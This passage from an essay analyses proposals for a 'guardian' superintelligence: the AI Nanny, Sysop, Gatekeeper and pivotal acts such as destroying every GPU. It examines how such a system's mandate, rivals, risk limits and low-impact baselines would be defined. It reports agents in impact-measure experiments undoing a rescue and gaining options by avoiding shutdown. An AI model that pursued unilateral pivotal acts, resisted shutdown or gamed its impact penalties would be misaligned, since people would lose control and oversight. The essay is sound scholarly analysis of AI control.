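Turchin and colleagues hope for a middle path, with a system strong enough to control research and weak enough for people to control it. The lower of their four levels reduce the danger that the system will take over, but they depend more heavily on human institutions. The first level closely resembles another Tegmark scenario, listed by Conn as "1984", in which a human surveillance state bans certain kinds of AI research. Like Goertzel, they think that creating a Nanny may require a world government. They doubt that one will form peacefully under present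 conditions, though an AI disaster might persuade countries to give up some sovereignty. The four levels have no end date and no rule for a handover. At the lower levels, governments might keep control from the beginning, which leaves open which governments would have it.

### One act, then stop

The guardian designs described so far limit what the AI may do but leave it in place. A designer could instead give the AI one protective job and have it stop when finished. In entries for Arbital, an online encyclopedia, Yudkowsky described a task-directed AI as one that follows human orders of limited scope, each achievable with limited effort. He contrasted it with a sovereign, an AI that pursues long-term goals in the world on its own initiative. The Sysop and the Gatekeeper would both be sovereigns in this sense.

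He thought a task-directed AI would still be extremely hard to build safely, but easier than a sovereign, because its operators can question it before and after each task and it does not need to understand everything humans value. One of his test cases is an order to put two strawberries that match cell for cell on a plate, and then do nothing else. Making the strawberries requires extraordinary technical ability. Stopping afterward is difficult because a system that maximizes its chance of success can always do something more, such as checking the strawberries again or guarding the plate.

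Yudkowsky used the term "pivotal act" for an action that makes a large positive difference to the very distant future. Copying strawberries would not qualify, and neither would curing cancer, because the next AI project could still kill everyone. His examples include temporarily preventing hostile superintelligences from arising and enhancing human intelligence far beyond its present limits. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he gave the example of destroying every GPU, the type of chip developers use to train AI. He said he was not proposing this, but using it to indicate roughly how powerful the act would have to be.

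A task-directed AI would not choose its successor or judge whether a majority really objected to its plans. Once it finished its task, humans would make the decisions again. But its operators would have the most power, because they could give it another order. Yudkowsky pointed out that the temptation to do so lasts for as long as anyone uses the system. Humanity as a whole would regain the power to decide only if the operators lost the ability to issue a second command.

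The protection may also be temporary. Suppose an AI destroys the world's advanced chips and the industry needs eight years to recover. The danger returns in the ninth year unless people have used the time to learn how to build a safe superintelligence, or have agreed not to build one. If the operators repeat the act every eight years, the system is in effect a Gatekeeper.

In a 2022 essay on "pivotal act" intentions, the AI researcher Andrew Critch objected to the plan that one team should use a safe AI to shut down all other AI projects by force. He argued that the plan does harm long before anyone can carry it out. Other developers who hear about it have reason to fear the team, race against it and refuse to cooperate on safety. Members of the team have reason to distrust one another, since somebody will have to control the machine. He also thought that supporters of the plan gave up too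 quickly on outside regulation. A laboratory could demonstrate the dangers of AI and help others monitor and govern it, so that many institutions would bring about the necessary change together.

Three years earlier, Turchin and colleagues had raised a similar worry about states. If the first powerful AI appeared in the United States and had to stop another from appearing in China, stopping it could be an act of war. A rival government might launch a nuclear strike to prevent anyone from finishing such an AI. Even the intention to build one could attract the attention of foreign and domestic secret services.

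Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, published two months after Critch's essay, contains the main reply. He argued that nobody had named an act both weak enough for an AI to perform safely and strong enough to stop another developer from destroying the world soon after. Persuading most laboratories to be careful does not help if one careless laboratory is enough to cause the disaster. Defenders of pivotal acts can add that such an act need not involve force, since one of Yudkowsky's own examples is enhancing human intelligence.

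The reply is a reason to want a decisive result, but a much weaker reason for one team to pursue it without anybody's authority, because a coalition of governments could order the same act. Most of the harms Critch describes would then be smaller, though a country outside the coalition might still feel threatened. But a coalition takes time to form, so the disagreement depends largely on how long the leading project would stay ahead and whether governments could agree on anything in that time.

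### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | What it prevents | Other goals | Duration | Handover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goertzel's AI Nanny | Technologies that could threaten its other goals | Help abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity | Up to 200 years | To a more intelligent AI |
| Sysop | Violations of individual rights | Do what people ask, within the rules | No end date | None |
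| Quiet singleton | Threats to security and perhaps to other background conditions | Possibly some minimal tasks of government | Possibly permanent | None |
| Gatekeeper | The creation of another superintelligence | None | Permanent | None |
| Protector God | Unhappiness, where it can act without removing the feeling of control | Maximise human happiness | No end date | None |
| Non-self-improving Nanny | The creation of dangerous AI | None | No end date | None, though governments might control it throughout |
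| Single-task system | Whatever the task covers, such as rival AIs for some years | None | Until it completes the task | Control stays with its operators |

The Sysop, the quiet singleton, the Gatekeeper, the Protector God and the non-self-improving Nanny have no handover. Only Goertzel's instructions include one, and it transfers power to another machine.

The Gatekeeper has only one duty, but that duty has no end point, because it lasts for as long as anyone is able to build a rival. Goertzel could set a time limit for his Nanny because it is needed only until people learn what kind of superintelligence they should want. To give the Gatekeeper a similar limit, its designers would have to specify when a second superintelligence would be acceptable, and that requires a view about what such a machine should be like.

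## Choosing what the system must prevent

An order to prevent catastrophe is incomplete until someone specifies which events are catastrophes. A plague that kills two billion people is a catastrophe by any ordinary standard, but a system ordered only to prevent extinction could let it happen. If the designers don't define "catastrophe", the system will have to, and people may not learn its definition until the system acts or fails to act.

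Designers could require the system to prevent at least three kinds of event, each defined by a different clause. An extinction clause covers human extinction. A potential clause covers every existential catastrophe, including events that leave people alive but ruin their future. A death-toll clause covers any event that would kill more than a stated number of people, say 100 million.

The extinction clause needs several qualifications, although it looks the simplest. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) points out that humanity will eventually die out whatever anyone does, if only because of the heat death of the universe, so the clause can cover only premature extinction. She also sees no cause for concern if *Homo sapiens* disappears merely because our descendants evolve into another species. The best definition she finds along these lines is "the premature extinction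 of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". This wording includes descendants who settle other planets and excludes unrelated aliens. However, a guardian that followed it could let every human die, provided that intelligent and sentient machines lived on.

The potential clause comes from Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord. Greaves quotes Bostrom's definition, which covers extinction and also "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development", where "its" refers to Earth-originating intelligent life. Ord's definition is "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". It omits "desirable" but still requires a judgement about which potential is desirable, because humanity also has the potential to fill the galaxy with misery, and Ord is not trying to preserve that.

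The death-toll clause depends least on a view of the good life. It also answers a criticism of Bostrom in the *Endgame Philosophy* chapter of *Calamity Theory*, which says he sets the threshold so high that it excludes mass suffering short of extinction. But about 60 million people die every year from all causes, so the clause has to specify deaths from a single event. If a pandemic kills 60 million people and a mutated strain kills another 50 million two years later, the guardian must decide whether that is one event or two. Somebody also has to choose the limit. A limit of 500,000 would require the guardian to stop a civil war that would otherwise kill a million people, while a limit of 100 million would not.

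### Peaceful replacement by machines

De Garis has spent decades on a case where these clauses lead to different answers. In *What If AI Succeeds?* (1989), he expected the politics of the twenty-first century to center on who or what should be the dominant species, and called for a world conference about it. He calls the new machines "artilects", short for artificial intellects, and predicts in *The Artilect War* that they will have trillions of trillions of times the mental capacity of humans.

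The Cosmists want to build artilects, machines far more intelligent than humans. Hugo de Garis's essay *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* describes their cause as a religion compatible with science, and their goal as creating the next dominant species. Their opponents, the Terrans, fear that artilects might regard humans as pests and exterminate them. A third camp, the Cyborgists, want to become artilects themselves. Singularity Weblog's *Hugo de Garis on AI* summarises his forecast that the Terrans will go to war with the other two camps in the second half of this century and that billions may die. The forecast is speculative, but the disagreement about whether machines should succeed us does not depend on it.

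Suppose the Cosmists win by persuasion. Over several generations, people stop having biological children and raise artificial ones instead, until the last human dies peacefully of old age. If "humanity" means the species, the extinction clause requires the guardian to stop this. Banning artificial minds might not be enough. If people still didn't want children, the guardian would have to arrange for some to be born anyway.

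Greaves's revised wording would permit the replacement if the machines were sentient, so the guardian would need to know whether they were. She adds in a note that even a takeover by machines without feelings need not be a catastrophe if they went on to create many other beings with good lives.

The potential clause would also permit it under some conditions. *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes Ord's statement that "humanity" in his definition should include any new kinds of moral agents we give rise to, and Bostrom's view that there is no reason to think the biological species tracks what we have reason to value. Terrans think the species does track this, so designers who adopt Ord's definition have already decided against them.

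The death-toll clause allows peaceful replacement because nobody dies early. Replacement becomes a problem if people move into machines through a scan that destroys the brain, because the guardian would then have to decide whether 100 million such scans are 100 million deaths or whether those people are still alive in the machines.

Only the death-toll clause plainly requires the guardian to prevent a war like the one de Garis predicts. A war that killed three billion people and left five billion would not trigger the extinction clause, and it would not trigger the potential clause if civilisation could recover.

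### A stable tyranny

Greaves describes a totalitarian government that takes over the world and uses advanced technology to make itself almost impossible to remove. It will probably last until humanity dies out, but there is about a 1% chance that someone will overthrow it.

The extinction clause gives the guardian no reason to interfere with the tyranny. The clause might even give the guardian a reason to protect the regime, since a police state that closes every dangerous laboratory could make extinction less likely. The death-toll clause also allows the tyranny as long as its killings stay below the limit.

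Of the three clauses, only the potential clause could rule it out. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) counts an unrecoverable dystopia as an existential catastrophe, alongside extinction and the unrecoverable collapse of civilisation. In such a dystopia, civilisation survives but is stuck in a terrible form, "with little or no value".

To apply this, the guardian needs to know what "potential" means. Greaves concludes that humanity's potential has to mean something like expected value, the average value of all possible futures, weighted by how likely each one is. She also considers defining it as the value of the best future still possible, but on that definition the tyranny destroys no potential, because the 1% chance of escape keeps the best future possible.

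Suppose a free future is worth 100 and the takeover leaves a 1% chance of one. Someone who hates the regime values a future under it at 5, so the expected value after the takeover is 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 5, or about 6. By this person's values, the takeover has destroyed 94% of humanity's potential. Someone who prizes order and shared faith values a future under the regime at 60, so the expected value is about 60 and the loss is about 40%, which may not be drastic enough to count as a catastrophe. The two agree about every fact, so the guardian can't decide whether a catastrophe has occurred without choosing between their values.

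The choice is even harder if the inhabitants like the regime. According to the EA Forum's entry on dystopias, Ord divides them into those that nobody living under them wants, those that only some want, and those that most or all want. To prevent the last kind, the guardian would have to overrule most of humanity in favor of a future they did not want.

The potential clause could also expand well beyond tyranny. MacAskill (2025) argues in *Better Futures* that avoiding catastrophe is not enough, because a future in which we survive could still fall far short of what is possible. He offers this as a reason for people to aim higher, but a guardian that calculates expected value could treat it as a reason to interfere in elections. If an election made a comfortable, mediocre future much more likely than a magnificent one, the loss of expected value could be as large as the loss from a coup. To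 keep the guardian out of elections, the designers would have to explain why the clause covers coups but not elections. Consent might explain the difference, but that criterion would also permit a dystopia if enough people supported it.

### The computing-power case

Under coherent extrapolated volition, the selfish majority that Yudkowsky worried about could go beyond excluding the decent minority and permit torture. In his example, only 20% of people care about being good to others, and the rest might let anyone with computing power do anything with it, "including creating innocent sentients and torturing them". The victims would not exist when the vote was held, and the only voters to lose anything would be the minority who cared.

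Yudkowsky feared the outcome he was describing but declined to forbid it in advance, partly because every extra rule adds complexity and another chance of error. He expected that if he wrote down ten inalienable rights, he would get at least three wrong. He guessed that humanity's own first decision would include a bill of rights against such horrors.

Under a minimal mandate, the same result can happen without a vote. Suppose the owner of a private data centre creates ten million minds and keeps them in agony. No human dies and no rival appears, so the extinction clause does not apply. The death-toll clause does not apply either if it covers only humans. If it also covers digital minds, the owner can comply by keeping them alive.

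The potential clause may not help either. Greaves imagines a sadist who creates more tortured people this century than are expected to live after 2200. The sadist then dies and life returns to normal. This could lose as much expected value as extinction would, but Bostrom and Ord both require the damage to be permanent, so the case falls outside their definitions. Greaves thinks it may be reasonable to leave it out, since it is unrealistic and a narrower definition helps researchers concentrate on real dangers. The omission is harmless in a research definition, but a guardian instructed to prevent only what that definition covers would let the sadist carry on.

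The guardian would leave humans free to outlaw torture themselves, so a defender could argue that its inaction is not approval. But humans might be unable to enforce the law. If the owner has good enough defences, the police may need a very powerful AI to get past them, and the guardian has orders to stop anyone from building one. A designer could instead add an explicit clause against torturing created minds. The post *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* treats suffering catastrophes as a separate category that overlaps with existential ones, so a designer who wants protection from both would need to name both. A suffering clause would require a test for which programs can suffer and a way to inspect private computers.

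| Case | Extinction clause | Potential clause | Death-toll clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peaceful replacement by machines | Forbids it if "humanity" means the species | Permits it if the machines can build a future worth having | Permits it, unless moving into a machine counts as dying |
| Stable world tyranny | Permits it | Forbids it if life under the regime has little value | Permits it below the limit |
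| Torture of created minds | Permits it | Permits it if it is temporary | Permits it while the victims live |

Designers can't solve the problem by adopting all three clauses, because the clauses can conflict. If the guardian judged that machines would make far better use of the future than humans, the potential clause could require it to let machines replace humans, or even to stop people from preventing this. The extinction clause would still require it to keep the species going. The designers would have to decide which clause takes priority, and so again whether the species or the value of its future matters more.

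### What counts as a rival

Most of the guardians in these proposals must also stop rivals, so the mandate must define "rival" too. A reasonable first attempt is to define it as a superintelligence outside the guardian's control that could, if it tried, stop the guardian from carrying out its protective duties. This is narrower than the Nanny's ban on threatening technologies, which could cover weapons and jamming equipment as well as minds, but it still leaves some difficult cases.

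A woman might upload her mind and then improve it until she could outwit the guardian. Defining a superintelligence as an AI leaves it unclear whether she is one. If she is, the Cyborgists lose, because the guardian will limit how intelligent anyone may become. If she isn't, people who stay as they are have to trust her, and anyone who wants to build a forbidden AI can start from a human brain and enhance it beyond recognition. De Garis doubts that the distinction between enhanced humans and AIs would last. Goertzel reports that de Garis thinks a grain of sand could in principle compute far more than the whole human race does now, so the human part of a merged mind would soon be irrelevant.

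AIs built to help the guardian are also hard to classify. If every powerful AI counts as a rival, people lose the medicines and discoveries that friendly systems could have provided, along with any independent check on the guardian. If allies are exempt, somebody has to certify them. If the guardian does this, an AI that disagrees with it about what is dangerous will probably fail the test, even if that AI is right.

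A state could also become too strong for the guardian without owning a superintelligence, by running thousands of specialised systems for hacking, manufacturing and war. The definition above doesn't cover such a state, so the guardian might have to let it grow until it could seize the world. Broadening the definition to anything that could stop the guardian would solve this, but governments would then lose the means to resist the guardian, and small countries would lose the protection of stronger allies. A parliament with a working off switch would also be a rival under the broader definition, so the designers would have to exempt lawful shutdown and say which laws count.

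Defining rivals by power also means that a weaker guardian has more rivals. Goertzel wanted his Nanny to avoid raising its own intelligence quickly, which makes it safer in one respect. But as human technology advanced, more ordinary projects would become strong enough to stop the Nanny, and the prohibition would cover them without any change in its wording.

### How much risk is too much

Even a perfect definition of catastrophe would not tell the guardian which activities to stop, because almost every activity has some chance of causing one and very few are certain to. In Greaves's example, helping someone across the road changes the timing of later events and so, eventually, which people are born, and one of those people might found a permanent tyranny a century later. A guardian that had to prevent any chance of catastrophe would have to stop almost everything, so it needs a level of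 risk below which it leaves people alone.

In this invented example, the world starts 10,000 advanced research projects a year. Of these, 9,000 each carry a 1 in 100 million risk of causing a catastrophe, 900 each carry a 1 in a million risk, and 100 each carry a 1 in 10,000 risk. The risks are independent, and one catastrophe would end everything.

When risks are this small, adding them gives nearly the exact total for a year:

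- 9,000 × 0.00000001 = 0.00009
- 900 × 0.000001 = 0.0009
- 100 × 0.0001 = 0.01

The sum is 0.01099, or about 1.1% a year. The chance of surviving 200 years is approximately e^(−200 × yearly risk), where e is about 2.718. With no bans, that is e^(−2.198), or 11%.

| Projects the guardian bans each year | Remaining yearly risk | Chance of surviving 200 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01099 | 11% |
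| The 100 riskiest | 0.00099 | 82% |
| The 100 riskiest and the next 900 | 0.00009 | 98% |
| All 10,000 | 0 | 100% |

"Minimal" could mean the fewest bans or the least risk, so the word alone doesn't settle what the guardian should ban. To minimize bans, the guardian should ban nothing, and humanity will probably die, whereas to minimize risk it should ban all research. A designer who wants something in between has to say how much research is worth giving up for how much safety.

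Each successive ban stops more projects for the same gain in survival. Over 200 years, the guardian stops about 280 projects for each percentage point of survival it gains by banning the riskiest group. Banning the next group stops about 11,000 projects per point, and banning the last stops about a million. On these figures, there is a good case for the first ban and a poor one for the last, at least if the projects are useful. The figures don't settle whether to ban the middle group, which might include the research that would have cured Alzheimer's disease.

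The answer also depends on how much weight we give future generations. Once the guardian has banned the 100 riskiest projects, banning the 900 as well raises the chance of surviving the next 40 years from 96% to 99.6%. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today might prefer to keep the research. Over 1,000 years, the same ban raises the chance from 37% to 91%, so someone who cares equally about every generation would find it hard to reject.

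Setting a target for survival, instead of a risk limit for each project, can force the guardian to choose between equally dangerous projects. If the target is a 90% chance of survival over 200 years, the guardian can allow all 9,000 of the safest projects but only about 436 of the 900 medium-risk ones. Those 900 are equally dangerous, so it must choose among them by lottery, by auction or by judging which research is most worthwhile. A limit for each project avoids this choice, but teams could evade it by splitting up their projects. A team whose project carries a 1 in 10,000 risk could divide it into a hundred parts with a risk of 1 in a million each, and the total danger would stay the same.

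### What nearly everyone agrees on

Supporters of a minimal mandate have a good answer to some of this. Almost everyone wants humanity to avoid extinction, whatever they think makes life worth living. A monk, a hedonist and a socialist all need living people for the things they care about. Even most Cosmists would want to stop a plague that would kill everyone next year, because the people who were going to build the artilects would die too. Goertzel notes that humanity might vanish and leave no intelligence to replace it, which would satisfy nobody in de Garis's three camps.

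The agreement has exceptions. Greaves lists several views on which premature extinction may not be enormously bad, or even bad at all. Some philosophers judge an outcome by how it affects particular people, and it is unclear whether they must count the absence of future generations as a great loss. Others give relief from suffering very strong priority over happiness, or think humans harm other animals so much that the world would be better without us. Many people with these views would still oppose a plague because of what it would do to its victims. Agreement against killing everyone is therefore wider than agreement against extinction itself, but it doesn't cover peaceful replacement by machines. Greaves also thinks that people who don't regard extinction as very bad would probably still count a technologically enabled totalitarian takeover as a catastrophe, which the extinction clause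 doesn't cover.

People who want the same outcome can still disagree about what they would give up for it. The monk and the socialist may both want humanity to survive but disagree about the 900 middle projects. They may also disagree about rivals, since someone can dread extinction and think that several competing superintelligences would be safer than one. Their shared wish for humanity to survive supports sending the guardian to disable a laboratory that is about to release a deadly pathogen. It gives much weaker support to closing a laboratory with a one-in-a-million chance of an accident, or to stopping a woman from improving her own mind.

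## Choosing what counts as leaving people alone

A guardian with a minimal mandate must prevent certain events and otherwise leave people alone. Suppose a new virus will kill 40 million people within two years unless somebody stops it. A guardian whose mandate covers only extinction has no duty to act, but it could make a vaccine in a week. Whether making the vaccine counts as interference depends on which baseline, or comparison world, the designers choose.

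### Three baselines

This problem came up in the 2010s in research on low-impact AI. A robot that carries a box across a room should not break a vase on the way, even if nobody thought to mention vases. One solution is to penalise the robot for changing its surroundings, whatever the change is. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, hoped that this would make even a very powerful AI safe. They gave it the utility function

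U = u − μR

where u is its score on the task, R is its impact on the world, and μ sets how much impact counts against it. They measured impact by comparison with the world in which nobody ever succeeds in switching the AI on.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compared three baselines, which have simpler names here:

- The switch-on baseline is the world as it was when the AI started.
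- The never-acted baseline is the world as it would be now if the AI had done nothing since it started.
- The one-step baseline is the world as it would be if the AI had done everything it has done except its latest action.

The researchers tested these baselines on a simple learning program in tiny simulated worlds. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi toward a hungry customer, and the agent only has to walk to a goal. With the switch-on baseline and either of two measures of change, the agent took the sushi off the belt, because the customer eating it would have been an irreversible change. In another world, the belt carries a vase toward a fall, and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. With the never-acted baseline, most versions of the agent lifted the vase off, collected the reward, and then put the vase back on the belt to be smashed. The vase would have broken if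 the agent had done nothing, so keeping it intact counted as an impact.

The one-step baseline avoided both mistakes. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) designed it in *Conservative Agency* to penalize an agent once for each change, when the agent makes it, so the agent has no reason to undo a rescue.

### The epidemic under each baseline

The 40 million people whom the virus would kill were alive when the guardian was switched on. Their deaths would be an enormous change under the switch-on baseline, so the guardian has a reason to make the vaccine. It has the same kind of reason to stop old people from dying, a parliament from abolishing inheritance tax, and a country from changing its religion.

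Under the never-acted baseline, the 40 million die. The vaccine would save them, which would be a large departure from the baseline, so a guardian trying to leave the world alone should not make the vaccine. The one-step baseline gives the same answer at this point, because the guardian has not yet done anything about the virus.

The two baselines give the guardian different incentives once it has acted. Suppose governments persuade it to make the vaccine, and the vaccine works. Under the never-acted baseline, the survivors still count as a difference from the world the guardian is trying to stay close to. Like the agent with the vase, the guardian therefore has a reason to let them die of something else, or even to kill them. It has no such reason under the one-step baseline.

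But the one-step baseline fails in another version of the case. Suppose the guardian caused the epidemic. It raided a secret weapons laboratory, as its mandate required, and cut the power, so a freezer warmed up and the virus escaped. If the guardian had never acted, there would have been no epidemic, so the never-acted baseline gives it a reason to stop the spread. Under the one-step baseline, the virus will keep spreading if the guardian does nothing, so the vaccine counts as interference.

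| Situation | Switch-on baseline | Never-acted baseline | One-step baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| The virus arises naturally | Stop it | Let it spread | Let it spread |
| The guardian has already saved the victims | Keep them alive | Undo the rescue | Do not undo the rescue |
| The guardian's own raid released the virus | Stop it | Stop it | Let it spread |

Krakovna, who posts on LessWrong as "Vika", described this flaw in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020). In her example, an agent driving a car has accelerated and will run a red light and hit a pedestrian unless it brakes. Designers can make the agent predict the collision and receive the penalty for it when it accelerates. But that penalty is the same whether or not the agent brakes later, so it has no reason to brake, and braking may even add to its penalty.

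She preferred returning to the never-acted baseline and rewarding the agent for as long as the vase stays intact. This works when the designers want what the agent has saved. But a minimal guardian has no goal of keeping epidemic survivors alive, so nothing would offset its reason to undo the rescue. Researchers still disagree about which baseline to use. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the one-step baseline because it never penalises doing nothing or penalises the same action twice.

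A commenter on Vika's post asked whether the baseline should be given a value, since what happens by default is sometimes terrible. She answered that a baseline describes what happens by default, not what should happen. If an AI is never deployed and somebody dies in the meantime, the death is not part of its impact. This is a sensible way to measure what a robot has caused, but when designers use the same baseline to decide what a guardian may do, they allow the guardian to let 40 million people die without having to justify itself. Many moral views reject this, including any that requires people to save a life when they can do so with little sacrifice.

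Choosing a baseline also involves a view about how good the world already is. Turner and colleagues point out that each baseline rests on an assumption about where the world's useful order comes from. Choosing the switch-on baseline assumes that people have already arranged things well, while choosing the never-acted baseline means trusting the processes that were under way when the AI started. Choosing the one-step baseline means relying on people to keep rearranging things in response to the AI. A conservative who likes present institutions and a revolutionary who wants to replace them are unlikely to agree that people have already arranged things well.

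### How to measure a difference

The guardian also needs a way to measure how far the world has moved from its baseline. Krakovna and colleagues favoured relative reachability, which averages how much harder it has become for the agent to bring about each possible state of the world. One version counts only permanent losses, such as breaking a vase. Lifting the vase off the belt then carries no penalty, because someone can still break it later. A guardian using this version could make the vaccine even under the never-acted baseline, because the people it saved could still die in some other way.

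The measure that Turner and colleagues proposed counts gains as well as losses, so the vaccine would register as a very large impact. They included gains for safety, because an agent that avoids being switched off gains options, and a measure of losses alone would not penalize that.

The choice matters politically because it decides whether an uninvited gift counts as interference. If only the loss of options counts, the guardian might offer free housing and perfect medical care to everyone in a strict religious village that wants neither. Nobody loses an option at first, but the village may not survive once its young people no longer need their elders.

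One result offers some hope for a neutral measure. Turner and colleagues gave an agent a set of randomly generated goals and penalised it for changing its own ability to achieve them. In most of their test worlds, the agent avoided damage without being told what counted as damage, and as few as five random goals were enough. If this worked on a larger scale, a guardian might keep people's options open without a theory of which options are worth having.

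But the goals measure what the agent can do, and people's options may shrink while the agent's stay the same. Commenting on Vika's post, Turner said that a vase breaking on the other side of the planet would never show up in such a calculation. He also thought some comparisons, such as between running over pigeons and running over cats, depend on human values. Krakovna and colleagues suggested giving more weight to states that people care more about keeping within reach. They also suggested learning the weights from human feedback, but then whoever supplied the feedback would help define interference for everyone else.

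Armstrong and Levinstein tried to avoid such choices by tracking billions of unrelated facts, from the air pressure in Dhaka to closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. An AI could hardly take over the world without disturbing some of them. They also did not want to count an effect as high impact if almost anything could have caused it and nobody could have predicted it. In their example, an AI serves a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits, and he swings a very close election.

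A superintelligence might be able to predict how its actions would change who wins elections. The more it can foresee, the fewer of its effects are accidents, and the harder it becomes for it to do anything without knowingly changing such outcomes. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) argues that impact measures are hard to apply to advanced agents because they require the agent to observe the state of an environment that may be too complex to observe fully. A guardian that used the never-acted baseline would also have to work out, decades later, how history would have gone if it had never acted.

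### When the comparison world is a disaster

A guardian also has a problem that a robot with a box does not, because people build it on the assumption that the world would be in grave danger without it. Suppose that without the guardian's actions, humanity would have died out 30 years after the guardian started. From then on, the baseline world has no people in it, so the guardian can't use it to work out how people would be living if left alone, and every living person counts as a departure from the baseline.

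The one-step baseline has a similar weakness. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car along a winding road. If the agent does nothing, the car crashes, so a penalty based on that comparison would not discourage it from spilling coffee on the seats. The same problem arises with a guardian that is holding back several dangerous laboratories. If it stopped acting today, one of them might release a plague, and a curfew or the mass reading of private mail looks trivial by comparison.

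Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, compare the value of an AI's results with a baseline, the value people would get if nobody deployed it. Results below the baseline are detrimental. To distinguish minor harms, such as a broken vase, from catastrophes, they add a lower reference point called orthogonal value, which is the value of a course of events that has nothing to do with human preferences. Results are more catastrophic the further they fall from the baseline toward orthogonal value. In the paper's main examples, this means undoing more of what human activity has achieved.

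Their baseline suits an AI that people deploy in a safe world to speed up progress, but it can make a guardian look too good. Suppose a free future is worth 100, a future under the guardian's close control is worth 40, and extinction is worth 0. If humanity would have a 95% chance of surviving in freedom without the guardian, the baseline value is 95 and close control is very harmful. If the chance is 30%, the baseline value is 30 and the same control counts as an improvement. It may well be better than the likely alternative, but it does not leave people alone. The figure of 40 also depends on whose preferences are used. Marklund and colleagues use those of the AI's designer, which is reasonable for their purpose but leaves out the billions of other people who would live under a guardian.

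Redefining the baseline as a world in which the guardian prevents the catastrophe and does nothing else would still leave it ambiguous, because there are many ways to prevent a catastrophe. The guardian could expose a laboratory's owner to the police, disable the laboratory's freezer or buy the building, and each would lead to a different future. A designer would have to decide which method interferes least before the guardian could use this baseline, but the baseline was meant to determine that.

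### How people behave when they know about the guardian

A guardian can also change the world without doing anything, because people know it is there. Suppose a group of countries spends $2 billion a year on watching for new viruses and storing vaccines. Once the guardian exists, voters assume that it would stop any serious epidemic, and their parliaments cut the budget to $200 million. Then a new virus spreads, the guardian does not intervene, and 60 million people die, compared with 40 million if the guardian had never existed.

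Economists call this moral hazard, meaning that people take more risks when they expect someone else to bear the consequences. It could affect war as well as disease. A government that trusts the guardian to stop any nuclear exchange large enough to cause extinction might be more willing to start a conventional war.

Whether the guardian caused the extra 20 million deaths depends on what the never-acted baseline means. If it means the world in which nobody switched the guardian on, the guardian's existence caused those deaths, but if it means the world in which the guardian is on but idle, the guardian caused none of them. Krakovna and colleagues note that inaction can have either meaning and use the second for their agents. The choice makes little difference for a small robot, but for a guardian that everyone has heard of, the second meaning leaves out the effect of its existence, which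 may be its largest.

Armstrong and Levinstein proposed hiding the AI in a sealed box, so that outsiders could not tell whether it was running and only its decisions could affect anyone. They warned that if people learned the AI had done anything at all, the news might influence economic policy, philosophy and the future of AI research, and make low impact impossible.

A hidden guardian would avoid moral hazard, but nobody could consent or object to it. It would also have trouble staying hidden while it shut down laboratories. A public guardian could announce in advance that it will not stop epidemics, and some governments would then keep their vaccine stores. Others might not believe that a machine able to save 40 million people would choose not to. The size of these effects is hard to guess, and fear of the guardian might instead make some people too cautious, so that they avoid even harmless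 research.

### What non-intervention preserves

Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) is the best-known defence of the idea that an authority can leave people alone and still protect them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*, he held that only a minimal state is legitimate, because states must respect individual rights, including property and contract rights.

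The last part of the book presents this state as a framework for utopia. Nozick doubts that one kind of society could be best for people as different as Ludwig Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor and the baseball player Yogi Berra. Under the framework, people can found whatever communities they like, including ones with strict rules that the minimal state could never impose. Nobody may force others to join, and members may leave. A guardian that protected this framework would seem to come very close to a neutral default, since monks, communists and gamblers could each have their own town.

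But people need land to found a town. The monks can have their monastery only if they own a site or someone will sell them one, so their prospects depend on who owned what when the guardian started.

The economist and lawyer Robert Hale had examined this dependence half a century earlier in *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (1923), a review of a textbook by the economist Thomas Nixon Carver. Carver wanted the government to prevent violence and fraud, enforce contracts and mostly stay out of economic life. He thought that when the government protects property, it only stops people from using force against owners. Hale replied that it also stops people from using an owner's things peacefully, for example by walking into an empty field and planting beans.

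Hale then considered the options of a worker who owns no property. The worker must eat, but all the food belongs to someone, and the law forbids him to take it. The law also forbids him to use other people's land to grow food or their machines to make goods to sell. He can lawfully eat only if he accepts some owner's terms, which usually means working for wages. Hale concluded that the law of property coerces people into working for factory owners. Workers coerce owners in return by threatening to withhold their labour, and people's incomes depend on how much power each side has to coerce the other.

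Hale did not think this made property wrong. He wrote that to call an act coercive is "not by any means to condemn it", and he wanted to use the word without moral judgement. A defender of property could answer that a threat is coercive only if one has no right to carry it out, and an owner has every right to keep his beans. But Hale saw that if coercion means threatening to break a legal duty, then every legal system forbids private coercion by definition, and no one can learn anything about a system from the fact that it does.

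The argument's consequences depend on the guardian's mandate. A guardian that enforces property rights itself, like the Sysop, takes part in the coercion. One that prevents only extinction and rival AIs leaves enforcement to governments, but it still protects them from any rival that could have overturned their property laws. Hale's workers could also defend themselves by threatening to withhold their labour, and people under a guardian might lose that defence. If owners have robots that can do all the work, the threat has no force, but the law still keeps people off the land.

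Hale also noticed that the law sometimes treats doing nothing as a wrong. Starting a car is legal, but if the driver then fails to brake when reasonable care requires it, his victim can sue him. Krakovna's red-light example has the same structure, and courts do not use the one-step baseline in cases like this. By this standard, a guardian that disarmed every government and then watched one population massacre another could not excuse itself by saying it had done nothing that day.

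### The status quo as a choice

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein brought a similar charge against American judges in *Lochner's Legacy* (1987). In 1905, in *Lochner v. New York*, the Supreme Court struck down a law that limited bakers to ten hours' work a day. Sunstein argued that the Court had treated the existing distribution of wealth and legal rights as natural, so that only changing it seemed to take sides. Because the distribution was partly a product of law, keeping it took a side too. When the Court upheld a minimum wage for women in 1937, it described very low pay as a kind of subsidy to employers, since the public had to support workers who could not live on their wages. With that change of baseline, the lack of a minimum wage now needed a defence.

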